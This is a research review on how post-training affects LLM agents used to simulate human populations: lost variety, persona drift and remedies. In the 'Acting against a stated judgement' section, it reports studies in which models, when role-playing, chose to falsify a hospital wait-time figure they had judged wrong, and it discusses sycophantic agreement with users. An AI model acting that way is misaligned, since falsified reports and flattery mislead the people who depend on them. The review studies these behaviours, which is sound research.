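The extra training made the populations less varied on the personality questionnaire. The "options used" columns show how many of the five answer options a population effectively used, and coverage is the share of real people with a similar agent.

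| Model | Coverage, personality | Options used, personality | Options used, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| After persona training (CoSER-Llama-8B) | 0.16 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| After persona training (CoSER-Qwen-32B) | 0.56 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| After persona training and reinforcement learning (HER-32B) | 0.38 | 3.58 | 3.21 |

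Persona training reduced the variety of agents' answers to the personality questionnaire, and agents also followed their assigned traits less closely afterwards. On the moral dilemmas, however, every persona-trained version used more of the scale than its starting model. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that persona training narrows a population therefore does not hold for every task.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less certain than the effect of the fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B, so the two models may differ in more than the final training step. Switching off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning left its coverage at 0.64, so the reasoning does not seem to cause the collapse.

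Other kinds of training can preserve more variety. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model with a separately trained module for each of several social groups. The researchers counted the survey questions on which a simulated group gave only one answer. Across ten groups, including liberals, Germans and women, the average was 9.8 questions per group with persona prompts and 2.5 with OpinionGPT. It was 10 with no persona, so the persona prompts barely helped. Giving more than one answer doesn't make a simulated group accurate, but the result suggests that what a model learns from matters as much as whether it receives more training.

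### Similar models and a shared assistant

If post-training pushes every model towards the same kind of answer, using models from different companies won't restore much variety. Xiao and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that answers to open-ended requests repeat across models as well as within one. In the study of values described earlier, ten models from American and Chinese companies made almost identical choices in everyday dilemmas.

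Such similarity doesn't show that post-training is the cause. Companies train their base models on much of the same public text, which could make the models alike before post-training begins. The models also still differ in some ways. In fiction, for instance, Gemma models favour the name Elara, while others favour Elias.

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to Xiao and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in that space, the Assistant Axis, which controls the model's helpful identity and predicts when a persona will drift. Movement along this direction may explain why, in the long conversations, fictional characters' scores moved towards those of the model without a persona. If agents with different personas all move along it towards the assistant, they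 become less like their profiles and more like each other.

A direction that controls behaviour in a finished model may have existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues' account would allow for this, since it holds that post-training selects and refines a character the base model could already play. The Assistant Axis also concerns how a model behaves, so it doesn't explain why agents drift towards a particular view on taxes or immigration. Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment with Republican and Democratic answers is more direct evidence about that drift, because the researchers changed the training and the agents' opinions shifted accordingly.

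### Acting against a stated judgement

For the second failure, the closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tested whether models act on their own moral judgement. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can report 38 minutes, report 29, or ask for an extension.

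In one call, the model reads about Dana and judges which option is right. In a separate call, the prompt begins "You are Dana" and the model chooses what to do. OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged the honest figure to be right, but when prompted as Dana it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

The change from "Dana" to "you" could alter the choice without any temptation, so every scenario has a twin in which the bonus and the threat to jobs are gone. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated how much the pressure adds:

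excess = (acting − judging, with pressure) − (acting − judging, without pressure)

Here "acting" and "judging" are the probabilities the model gives to the wrong option in the two calls. To check the method, he also ordered each model to take the wrong option and measured how far its choices moved from its judgement.

| Model | Post-trained by | Excess (95% interval) | Shift when ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
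| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 0.028 (0.020 to 0.036) | 0.615 |
| Tulu 3, from Llama-3.1-8B | Ai2 | 0.001 (−0.007 to 0.010) | 0.602 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 0.018 (0.008 to 0.029) | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | −0.008 (−0.023 to 0.009) | 0.519 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.001 (−0.011 to 0.008) | 0.501 |

The first two rows matter most because Meta and Ai2 started from the same pre-trained Llama model. Only Meta's version shows the gap, so the difference must come from post-training. The two post-training methods differ in data, technique and chat format, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Ai2's version, Tulu 3, showed no gap even after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the difference arises early.

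In OLMo-3, too, the gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages hardly changed it. Preference training is the main suspected cause of the loss of variety, so the two failures may come partly from different training stages.

The gap is small on average, at 2.8 percentage points for Meta's model. It looks larger in the scenarios where OLMo-3's choices were mixed or clearly wrong. In 19% of these scenarios, OLMo-3 usually took the option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of their twins. Reblitz-Richardson selected these scenarios by the model's actions, so the 19% is not a general rate.

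Reasoning about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap between choice and judgement. Compared with restating the situation at similar length, it lowered the probability of the wrong option by 0.35 in Meta's model and 0.08 in OLMo-3. But reasoning seemed to make the models follow the written rule rather than protect the people affected. In another 264 scenarios where following an approval procedure would harm someone, reasoning made both models less likely to break the rule to protect that person. An agent that reasons first may therefore be more consistent but also more rule-bound than the person it represents.

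The study shows that post-training affects whether a model acts on a judgement it has just made under the same conditions. Its scenarios give the model a name and a job but no personality, and a judgement about what Dana should do is not a self-report, so the study doesn't show that post-training explains why personality scores fail to predict risk-taking in a card game.

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, may connect the two failures. Raters who like to hear that they are right will reward agreement. Xiao and colleagues, citing Sharma and colleagues (2024), treat sycophancy as a visible symptom of training for reward. If a simulated agent gives in to other agents as it would to a user, it loses its own opinion and contradicts any persona that describes it as stubborn.

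Not every post-trained model gives in easily. OLMo-3 showed little or no tendency to abandon its answer in 34 of Reblitz-Richardson's 40 scenarios where a user objected without offering new evidence. The models that Brockers and colleagues studied also differed in the direction of their agreement bias. Training can evidently produce agreeable models but doesn't always, so researchers have to measure the tendency in the model their simulation will use.

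### Why base models are a difficult baseline

A researcher measuring the whole effect of post-training on simulated people would ideally give the same personas to a model before and after that training. Xiao and colleagues avoided this comparison because a base model can't reliably follow a persona given only in a prompt. If its agents ignore their personas, the population may look varied because the answers are erratic, or uniform because the personas have no effect. Neither result would show how well the base model represents differences between people.

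Changing only the format of the prompt can also reverse a result. Chat models use markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, while a base model only continues plain text. Reblitz-Richardson tested the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo-3 in both formats, using the scenarios without pressure. The model was less likely to choose the wrong option when acting than when judging if the prompt was in plain text (by 0.019), but more likely to do so if the prompt was in its own chat format (by 0.033).

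A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because all the versions of Tulu 3 that Reblitz-Richardson tested showed a similar distortion, while Meta's model, built from the same base, did not. The Llama base model had an excess of 0.000 in plain text, but he does not conclude that Meta's training added the gap, because that format can give misleading results.

The firmest causal results therefore come from comparisons between models trained from the same starting point. Training on partisan answers changed agents' opinions, persona training narrowed the range of questionnaire answers in two models, and two ways of post-training one Llama model led to different gaps between judgement and action. The evidence linking training to post-trained models' friendlier self-descriptions, and to the resemblance between companies' models, is still only correlational. Raters have a measured bias towards familiar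 text, but nobody has isolated its effect on simulated populations.

Researchers could test this directly by post-training several copies of one base model, varying only how strongly the preference data reward familiar answers. All the copies would be able to follow a persona and use the same chat format, so researchers could give them identical personas and compare their survey answers, conversations and behaviour.

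## Attempts to keep agents varied and consistent

Few researchers who run simulations can redo a model's post-training, so most remedies instead change the rules of the discussion, the persona, the behaviour of an already trained model, or where an agent's opinion is stored. Verbalized Sampling and asking a model for a whole distribution of answers both produce more varied answers, but neither gives an agent a stable opinion to carry into a conversation.

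### Rules for the discussion

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways to slow the loss of disagreement in their groups of 25 agents. Disagreement declines even when the agents don't talk to each other, and all three methods target the further decline that conversation causes.

Private Anchor separates an agent's opinion from what the agent tells others. In each round, the agent writes a private reply that no other agent sees and a public reply that its neighbours read. The prompt for the public reply instructs the agent to rely 75% to 95% on its own view. The percentage rises to 95% when several neighbours have just moved in the same direction, apparently because they are following the group.

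Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate (OBMRD) changes how an agent sees other agents' arguments. The program removes names, merges near-duplicates and groups the remaining arguments by side. It adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to change one's mind. If one side has nearly vanished, the program shows that side's recent arguments again. The agent then answers twice, once with each side's arguments listed first:

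change in stance = the smaller of the two moves, if both go in the same direction

change in stance = 0, otherwise

Suppose an agent has a stance of −0.67. If one order would move it to +0.33 and the other to −0.33, the agent moves to −0.33. If only one order would move it, it stays at −0.67. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds also receives an argument for the opposite side and answers again.

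In Role-Grounding Reasoning, an agent first writes a sentence about the everyday concerns of its role, such as nurse or retiree, and must then use that sentence in its reasoning. The prompt does not allow agreement with others as a reason.

The table compares each strategy with ordinary groups that had the same model, topic, network and starting texts. Private Anchor has two rows because its public and private replies can differ. The one-sided column counts groups that lost more variance than their solo run did and ended with no agents on one side.

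| Strategy | Average final variance | Groups with more variance than the ordinary group | One-sided groups | Groups that lost at least half their variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | – | 53 | 105 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 | 46 | 89 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 | 36 | 104 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 84 | 5 | 91 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 | 47 | 84 |

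None of the strategies prevented the loss of variance. Ordinary groups lost half their variance after 2.8 rounds on average. OBMRD, Role-Grounding Reasoning and the public replies of Private Anchor delayed this by about a round. Private Anchor's private replies, which were supposed to protect an agent's independence, lost half their variance as early as the ordinary groups.

OBMRD worked best, but it restored just over half of the variance that conversation had removed, leaving the average final variance well below the 0.324 of agents writing alone. Part of that gain follows from the rule itself, which blocks any change that doesn't hold in both orders, whether or not the argument was good. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of arguments, so OBMRD may simply make agents less responsive. The model that scores stances also helps decide which changes count, so the measurement isn't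 independent of the method being tested.

Role-Grounding Reasoning made agents sound more distinct without making them disagree much more. By the last round, a simple text classifier could identify an agent's role from its reply 74% of the time, compared with 18% in ordinary groups and 16% by chance. But groups whose roles became easier to recognise did not reliably maintain more variance in opinion. This resembles the earlier finding that personas made agents' self-reports more stable but not their behaviour.

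Mixing personalities can also delay agreement. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents label excerpts from online maths tutoring and discuss their disagreements. If they still disagreed, a third agent decided. Pairs with different personas, such as one assertive and one empathetic agent, took longer to agree in four of six models. In three of those four models, a higher temperature weakened the effect.

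Borchers and colleagues compared the agents' labels for the excerpts with those of human experts and found that the extra disagreement didn't reliably make the labels more accurate. In most conditions, a single agent did at least as well as the group.

### Agents built from interviews

When a persona consists of a few demographic facts, the model has to fill in the rest. Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, tried using interviews with real people to supply more detail. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views, making up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and each agent's prompt included one person's full transcript.

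The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and repeated them two weeks later. GPT-4o agents gave the same answer as their human counterpart 68.85% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The study's best-known result is the ratio of the two:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% = 0.85

An agent predicted a person's answers 85% as accurately as that person reproduced them when asked again, which is different from getting 85% of the answers right. Random guessing would have matched 27% of answers. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for agents given the interview. The interview clearly helped, but agents could get much of the score without it.

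In 2026, Park and colleagues rewrote the study as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* and rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5. On the same survey questions, the new model was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o for every type of agent. Adding a person's other survey answers to the interview gained about three points more. This version also measured how well the agents reproduced the population:

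| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two survey questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average error in economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

For people, the error in the games is the difference between their own choices two weeks apart.

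Richer data made the simulated public more varied and less stereotyped, closing between half and two-thirds of the gap on the three survey measures. But the gain in variety depended on the model. With GPT-4o, agents given only demographics already had 0.94 of the human standard deviation, compared with 0.91 for agents given interviews and surveys. Some of GPT-4o's spread was probably noise, because its answers changed more from one run to the next. Even so, the lack of variety was much worse in the newer model, and the interviews partly corrected it.

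The interviews did not reduce trait-inconsistent behaviour in the economic games, where people divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and no type of prompted agent did better. The agents' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, even when the agents were given detailed self-reports. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

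They also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own responses. It reproduced the survey population better than the prompted agents did, restoring variety in the survey answers. Its error in the games was also slightly lower, at 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, which removed variety there.

A simulated population can vary too little even when its agents predict individuals accurately. Suppose each agent gives the best possible estimate of a person's score, and these estimates correlate 0.8 with the real scores. The estimates then have 0.8 times the standard deviation of the real scores and 64% of the variance. The other 36% comes from differences between people that the available information can't predict. Leaving out these differences reduces the average error of individual predictions but makes the population less varied.

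Accuracy in a survey is even weaker evidence of how agents will behave in groups. Every agent in the interview study answered alone, so the study didn't test whether an agent would give in to an argument as readily as its human counterpart. In the DEBATE experiment, agents' private opinions converged more than those of the people they represented, even though the agents began with those people's actual opinions and first posts.

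Collecting this much data is expensive. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. But a shorter interview might be enough, since removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

### Generating varied personas

When no interviews exist, a researcher can have a program write the personas. In earlier work, model-written life stories tended to make populations more one-sided. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Persona Generators* by deciding how the personas should differ before a model writes the details.

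The persona generator takes a setting and the dimensions on which people might differ, such as budget and diet for users of a food delivery app. It first gives each persona a position on every dimension, spreading the positions across the whole range. It then uses a language model to turn each persona's positions into a full description.

Paglieri and colleagues developed their persona-generating program with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. Each version produced 25 personas per questionnaire, and six measures scored how widely the personas' answers were spread. The starting program wrote childhood memories for the personas. After 500 rounds, the best programs instead described their beliefs and everyday ways of making decisions.

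The researchers then compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire. Coverage is again the share of the human population that has similar agents.

| Source of personas | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Other people, scored the same way | 91.1% |
| Best evolved generator | 62.9% |
| Generator rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6 for diversity | 54.1% |
| Personas based on US population statistics | 51.5% |
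| Life stories built from childhood memories | 44.0% |
| A name only | 28.1% |

Ninety-eight percent of the evolved personas stayed within the range of real human answers, so the wider coverage did not come from unrealistic personas. The test favours the method somewhat, because the generator is given the dimensions its personas should differ on. A persona written to be low in agreeableness is likely to answer a questionnaire that way.

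Paglieri and colleagues also examined the personas' free-text responses. After a car crash caused by a distracted driver, personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when their car was badly damaged, while some of the evolved personas became openly frustrated. In another test, the researchers counted how many different problems personas raised with a proposed product. The evolved population found 78.9% of the known problems with a service for people moving to London, compared with 73.7% for the generator rewritten by Claude. For a food delivery app, the difference was within the margin of error.

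The generator aims to include every kind of person, regardless of how common each kind is. This suits a search for unusual users of a product, but a researcher who wants to simulate an electorate must still weight the personas to match real proportions, which requires human data. The main experiments contained no group discussions, so it isn't known how long the added variety would last in one.

Another approach, *Parametric Social Identity Injection*, adds a persona's social identity directly to the model's activations while it processes the prompt, so that the identity doesn't depend only on text that may have too little effect on the answers. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) reports that this made simulated survey answers more accurate and more diverse in several models.

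### Training a model to keep its persona

Personas can also fade during a conversation. A simulated patient with depression, for instance, may become cheerful after a single reply from a therapist. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to stop doing this. They defined three measures, each scored by another language model:

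- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of an agent's lines that fit its persona.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict none of the agent's earlier lines.
- Question-and-answer consistency compares what the persona implies about the agent's beliefs with what the conversation implies about them.

The model judge agreed with human ratings about 77% to 80% of the time, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses. The human raters agreed with each other slightly less often.

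Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward in reinforcement learning, which made the model more likely to produce lines that fitted the persona. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately for casual conversation, for playing a student with a preferred way of learning, and for playing a patient. Consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These must be relative gains, since the untrained model scored 0.62 in casual conversation and the maximum is 1. The improvement lasted in dialogues of up to 60 turns.

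A different model could have achieved much of this without the training. Untrained Mistral-7B scored 0.96 in casual conversation, but in the student role it scored 0.73, below untrained Llama's 0.82, so no single model was best for every role.

The main results measure consistency within a conversation, but not how much agents with different personas differ. Training doesn't reward such differences either, because the judge scores one agent at a time. In Xiao and colleagues' study, extra persona training narrowed the range of personality answers, and models that followed their personas very closely tended to exaggerate them. An agent could also earn a high reward by exaggerating its persona, mentioning it in every line.

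The training might also make agents too rigid. People change their minds, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalise justified changes. A simulated patient who never responds to therapy is consistent but may not be realistic. In a study of persuasion, rewarding agents for keeping their personas' opinions would partly decide the result in advance.

Consistency with a persona is also not quite the same as behavioural coherence. The question-and-answer measure comes closer because it compares beliefs with conversation, but it starts from the persona rather than the agent's own self-report. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether training strengthens the link between an agent's self-reports and its choices in a separate task.

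### Opinions stored outside the model

A more radical remedy is to store each agent's opinion outside the language model. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a program stores it as a number between 0 (against) and 1 (for). One model turns that number into a statement. When another agent hears the statement, a model rates how strongly it supports the "for" side, and a fixed rule updates the listener's number.

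The rule works like a tally of evidence. F is the amount of evidence for a position and A the amount against it, while F_0 and A_0 are the amounts the agent starts with. If e is the rating of the statement, from 0 to 1, then

F_new = F_0 + γ × (F − F_0) + e

A_new = A_0 + γ × (A − A_0) + (1 − e)

opinion = F_new / (F_new + A_new)

The starting total, κ = F_0 + A_0, determines how stubborn the agent is. The number γ determines how fast the agent forgets what it has heard. In the main experiments γ was 0.7, so each statement lost 30% of its weight whenever a new one arrived.

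For example, two agents with a starting opinion of 0.8 might hear a statement rated 0.2. A flexible agent with κ = 1 starts with 0.8 for and 0.2 against. The statement adds 0.2 for and 0.8 against, which makes both totals 1, so its opinion drops to 0.5. A stubborn agent with κ = 16 starts with 12.8 for and 3.2 against. The same statement brings its totals to 13 and 4, so its opinion falls only to about 0.76.

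Disagreement can last because agents gradually forget what they hear but not their starting evidence. The combined weight of the statements an agent has heard can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, while its starting evidence keeps its full weight, κ. In the long run, the starting opinion makes up 16 / 19.3, or 83%, of the stubborn agent's opinion and 23% of the flexible agent's. If γ is 1, the agent forgets nothing, the weight of what it has heard grows without limit, and the starting opinion's share shrinks toward zero.

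Groups of 20 agents behaved as the rule predicts. They reached consensus when all were very flexible but kept disagreeing when some were stubborn. In the groups with stubborn agents, the Friedkin–Johnsen model explained 93% to 99% of the variance in final opinions across the four language models tested. Without forgetting, a group with the same stubborn agents ended almost unanimous.

The method also links an agent's stored opinion to what it says. Ratings of the agents' statements correlated between 0.94 and 0.97 with the speakers' stored opinions. This partly remedies the second failure, but only for speech about one fictional question, chosen so that the models would have no strong default opinion about it. Real topics could be harder.

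But whoever sets κ and γ largely decides whether the group will agree, so the researcher can learn much less from the simulation. The researchers chose 0.7 for γ after a trial without a language model showed that this value preserved disagreement. The simulation can show the effects of a given amount of stubbornness, but not how stubborn people are. The researchers compared the results with mathematical theory, not with human discussions.

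The rule also can't produce a tipping point, where a committed minority suddenly wins over the majority once it is large enough. Experiments on social conventions have found tipping points, but under this rule the majority's opinion shifted smoothly as the committed minority grew from 5% to 40% of the agents. A simulation using this layer would therefore show no tipping point even where real groups have one.

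### Mixing different models

The evidence so far doesn't support building a population from several models as a general remedy for convergence. Doing so might increase disagreement if agents converge because they share one model's default opinion.

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) compared populations of general-purpose models with populations that also contained specialist models fine-tuned on different data. Adding specialists made agents change their beliefs more often and increased consensus, with a large standardised effect of 1.41. Giving agents social roles had a much smaller effect on the population. The roles made individual agents switch back and forth between beliefs without moving them far from their initial beliefs.

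The models differed in knowledge as well as in default opinions, which may explain the result. Agents with something new to say can be more persuasive, so more variety at the start can lead to more agreement at the end. Roytburg and Ippolito cite a study by Kong and colleagues in which a mixture of models also produced less varied content over time.

Mixing models can also introduce differences unrelated to the simulated people. In Roytburg and Ippolito's social network, the same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b. Vocabulary and style identified the model behind an agent 92% of the time but its persona only 33%. If one model plays most of the farmers and another most of the teachers, a difference between the two groups may really be a difference between the models. Roytburg and Ippolito avoided this by rotating the models among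 the personas, and any study with mixed models needs a similar control.

Choosing one suitable model may matter more than combining several. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) started populations with equal numbers of strong supporters and strong opponents of a statement. Llama agents mostly drifted towards agreement, but more slowly when they talked mainly to like-minded agents. Gemma agents stayed split about 50 to 50 for all 100 steps, whoever they talked to. They avoided homogenisation, but a population whose opinions never change isn't a realistic model of persuasion either.

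### Gains and gaps

| Remedy | Problem it targets | Measured result | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion rules of Fadel and colleagues | Variety lost in conversation | More variance in 65 to 84 of 108 groups | Whether agents still respond to good arguments; larger models |
| Interviews and surveys used by Park and colleagues | Narrow range of answers; poor match with individuals | Standard deviation up from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human value; no gain in economic games | Conversations between agents |
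| Persona generators of Paglieri and colleagues | Too little variety before conversation | 62.9% coverage of people, against 54.1% for the best alternative | Group discussion; whether self-reports predict choices |
| Consistency training by Abdulhai and colleagues | Personas that fade in conversation | Consistency up by 20.6% to 58.5% | Variety between agents; choices in separate tasks |
| Opinions stored outside the model | Uncontrolled convergence; speech that doesn't match opinion | Lasting disagreement, close to the mathematical prediction | Real topics; comparison with people |
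| Mixed models | A shared default opinion | More consensus when specialists joined | Which mixtures, if any, preserve human-like disagreement |

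## What the two failures mean for simulating social behaviour

None of the remedies fully restores human variety or makes an agent's behaviour follow from its profile. Researchers who simulate people therefore need to know which conclusions each failure can spoil.

### A riot that depends on unusual people

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would riot, because each person would be waiting for 50 others.

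Simulated populations usually keep some of their variety, so a fairer test halves each person's distance from the average. The lowest threshold is then 24.75, so still nobody starts the riot. The table shows how many of the 100 join if outsiders start it.

| Crowd | Thresholds | No outsiders | 24 outsiders | 25 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full spread | 0 to 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half the spread | 24.75 to 74.25 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
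| No spread | All 49.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who studied the half-spread crowd would conclude that riots need a large push from outside, although the original crowd needs none. The average threshold is the same in all three crowds, so checking the average would not reveal the mistake.

This example is fragile by design. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, even the original riot would stop after one person. The example shows that losing variance can reverse an outcome, but not how often it does. Some outcomes occur even without variety, as in the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, where neighbourhoods separate even when everyone has the same preferences.

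Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether a research question could still be answered if every agent were replaced with the population average. Schelling's question could still be answered, but Granovetter's couldn't. They also say that realistic variety is needed to study inequality, polarisation, the influence of minorities and outcomes that depend on who acts first.

### Effects that look too large

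Lost variance can also mislead a researcher who never lets the agents interact. Psychologists often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which makes results on different scales comparable. Suppose a message shifts opinion by 0.2 human standard deviations, and a simulation reproduces that shift exactly but has only half the human standard deviation. The effect is then 0.4 when measured in the simulation's own standard deviations.

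The error grows when the researcher uses the simulation to plan a study with people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.4 requires only 100. With 100 per group, the real study would detect the real effect of 0.2 about 29% of the time. The researcher would probably miss it and might conclude that the message doesn't work.

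The sample needed to detect a difference of a given size shrinks with the square of the standard deviation. Within each political party, GPT-6.1-Sol's survey answers had 0.41 of the human standard deviation, so a study that needs 400 people would need only about 67 simulated ones. Narrow spread also makes trivial differences between simulated groups statistically significant. This could partly explain why so many effects that were not significant in people were significant in simulations.

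The calculation assumes the simulation reproduces the raw difference correctly. If the difference shrank along with the spread, the two errors would cancel out, so a researcher has to check both.

### Results that may come from the persona's wording

Suppose a researcher tells half of the agents that they are "agreeable and supportive" and the other half that they are "critical and blunt", and the agreeable groups reach consensus sooner. This may show only that agents follow instructions, not that agreeableness promotes consensus, because calling an agent "supportive" is close to telling it to support what others say.

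In research on people, the questionnaire measures a trait that already exists, and the researcher then tests whether it predicts something else. In the simulation, the persona is the only source of the trait. There is little reason to attribute the result to a personality unless the agent's self-report also predicts its behaviour in situations the persona doesn't mention.

A negative result is just as hard to interpret. When Han and colleagues' agreeable persona barely changed conformity, agreeableness might have been irrelevant to the task, or the persona might have changed the questionnaire answers without affecting behaviour. Bin Tareaf's agreeable populations, by contrast, converged strongly. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so a researcher can't predict behaviour from the word "agreeable" alone.

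Adding more agents doesn't solve this problem, because an experiment with 300 agents and three descriptions of an agreeable person still covers only three wordings. To draw a conclusion about agreeableness, the researcher needs many paraphrases and should treat the differences in their results as part of the uncertainty.

Small changes elsewhere in a prompt can matter too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) had 20 Llama agents exchange posts about free markets and planned economies. They compared each agent's new opinion with the prediction of a bounded-confidence model, which averages only similar opinions. They used another prompt to turn each agent's text into a number. That prompt originally asked whether the text was on one side and otherwise assigned it to the other, while a reworded version named both sides.

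In a fully connected network, this change raised the share of opinions on the wrong side from 11.8% to 44.0%. In three sparser networks, it rose by 3 to 14 percentage points. In a separate test with Llama 3, removing line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts reduced the average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

The reworded prompt affected how the program read opinions from the agents' texts, so the texts themselves may have been no different. Conclusions based on those numbers could still depend on the prompt's wording. The models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but researchers would need to test several wordings to establish that for a particular simulation.

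### Comparisons with human results

A simulation can reproduce the average human answer without reproducing the spread of answers, and it can reproduce both without predicting how any individual will respond. Studies that compare simulated and human results therefore need to score the average, the spread and the individual predictions separately.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested whole distributions. They combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests. Each of 45 models had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

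score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of the equal guess)

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real shares. If people split 70 to 30, the equal guess of 50 to 50 has an error of 0.2. A model that predicts 60 to 40 has an error of 0.1 and scores 50. A model that predicts 100 to 0 has an error of 0.3 and scores −50, although it picked the more popular answer. (The benchmark itself divides by the average error of the equal guess across a dataset, because the formula fails when people really do split equally.)

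Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning hardly helped. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 40.8 is not the limit for current models.

Models predicted stated opinions and self-descriptions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. They also did worse when predicting responses for a specific group than for the general population. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues selected questions on which groups differ, so the loss would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

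Post-training helped on questions where people mostly agree, by up to 40 points, but hurt on those where they were most divided. This fits earlier evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. However, Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from word probabilities and asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so some of the difference could come from how the answers were collected.

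Özkan's comparison also suggests that models do better at stating percentages than at playing one person at a time, so SimBench may overstate how well a population of agents would do.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is an agent built from extensive data about one real person. Olivier Toubia and colleagues created *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each. Twins built from it predicted held-out answers 87% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked the same questions again.

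The twins did worse on new material. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that a random sample of about ten people would be as accurate. This is slightly generous to the twins, because it squares the average error. Comparing the average errors directly gives a sample of about five. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

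The researchers scored each twin by how close its answer was to its human counterpart's. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 is off by one-sixth of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.83. The table also gives the correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the twins predict who scores higher than whom.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
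|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the ranking of people but hardly brought any twin closer to the person it represented. The twins answered more like the same model with no personal information than like those people.

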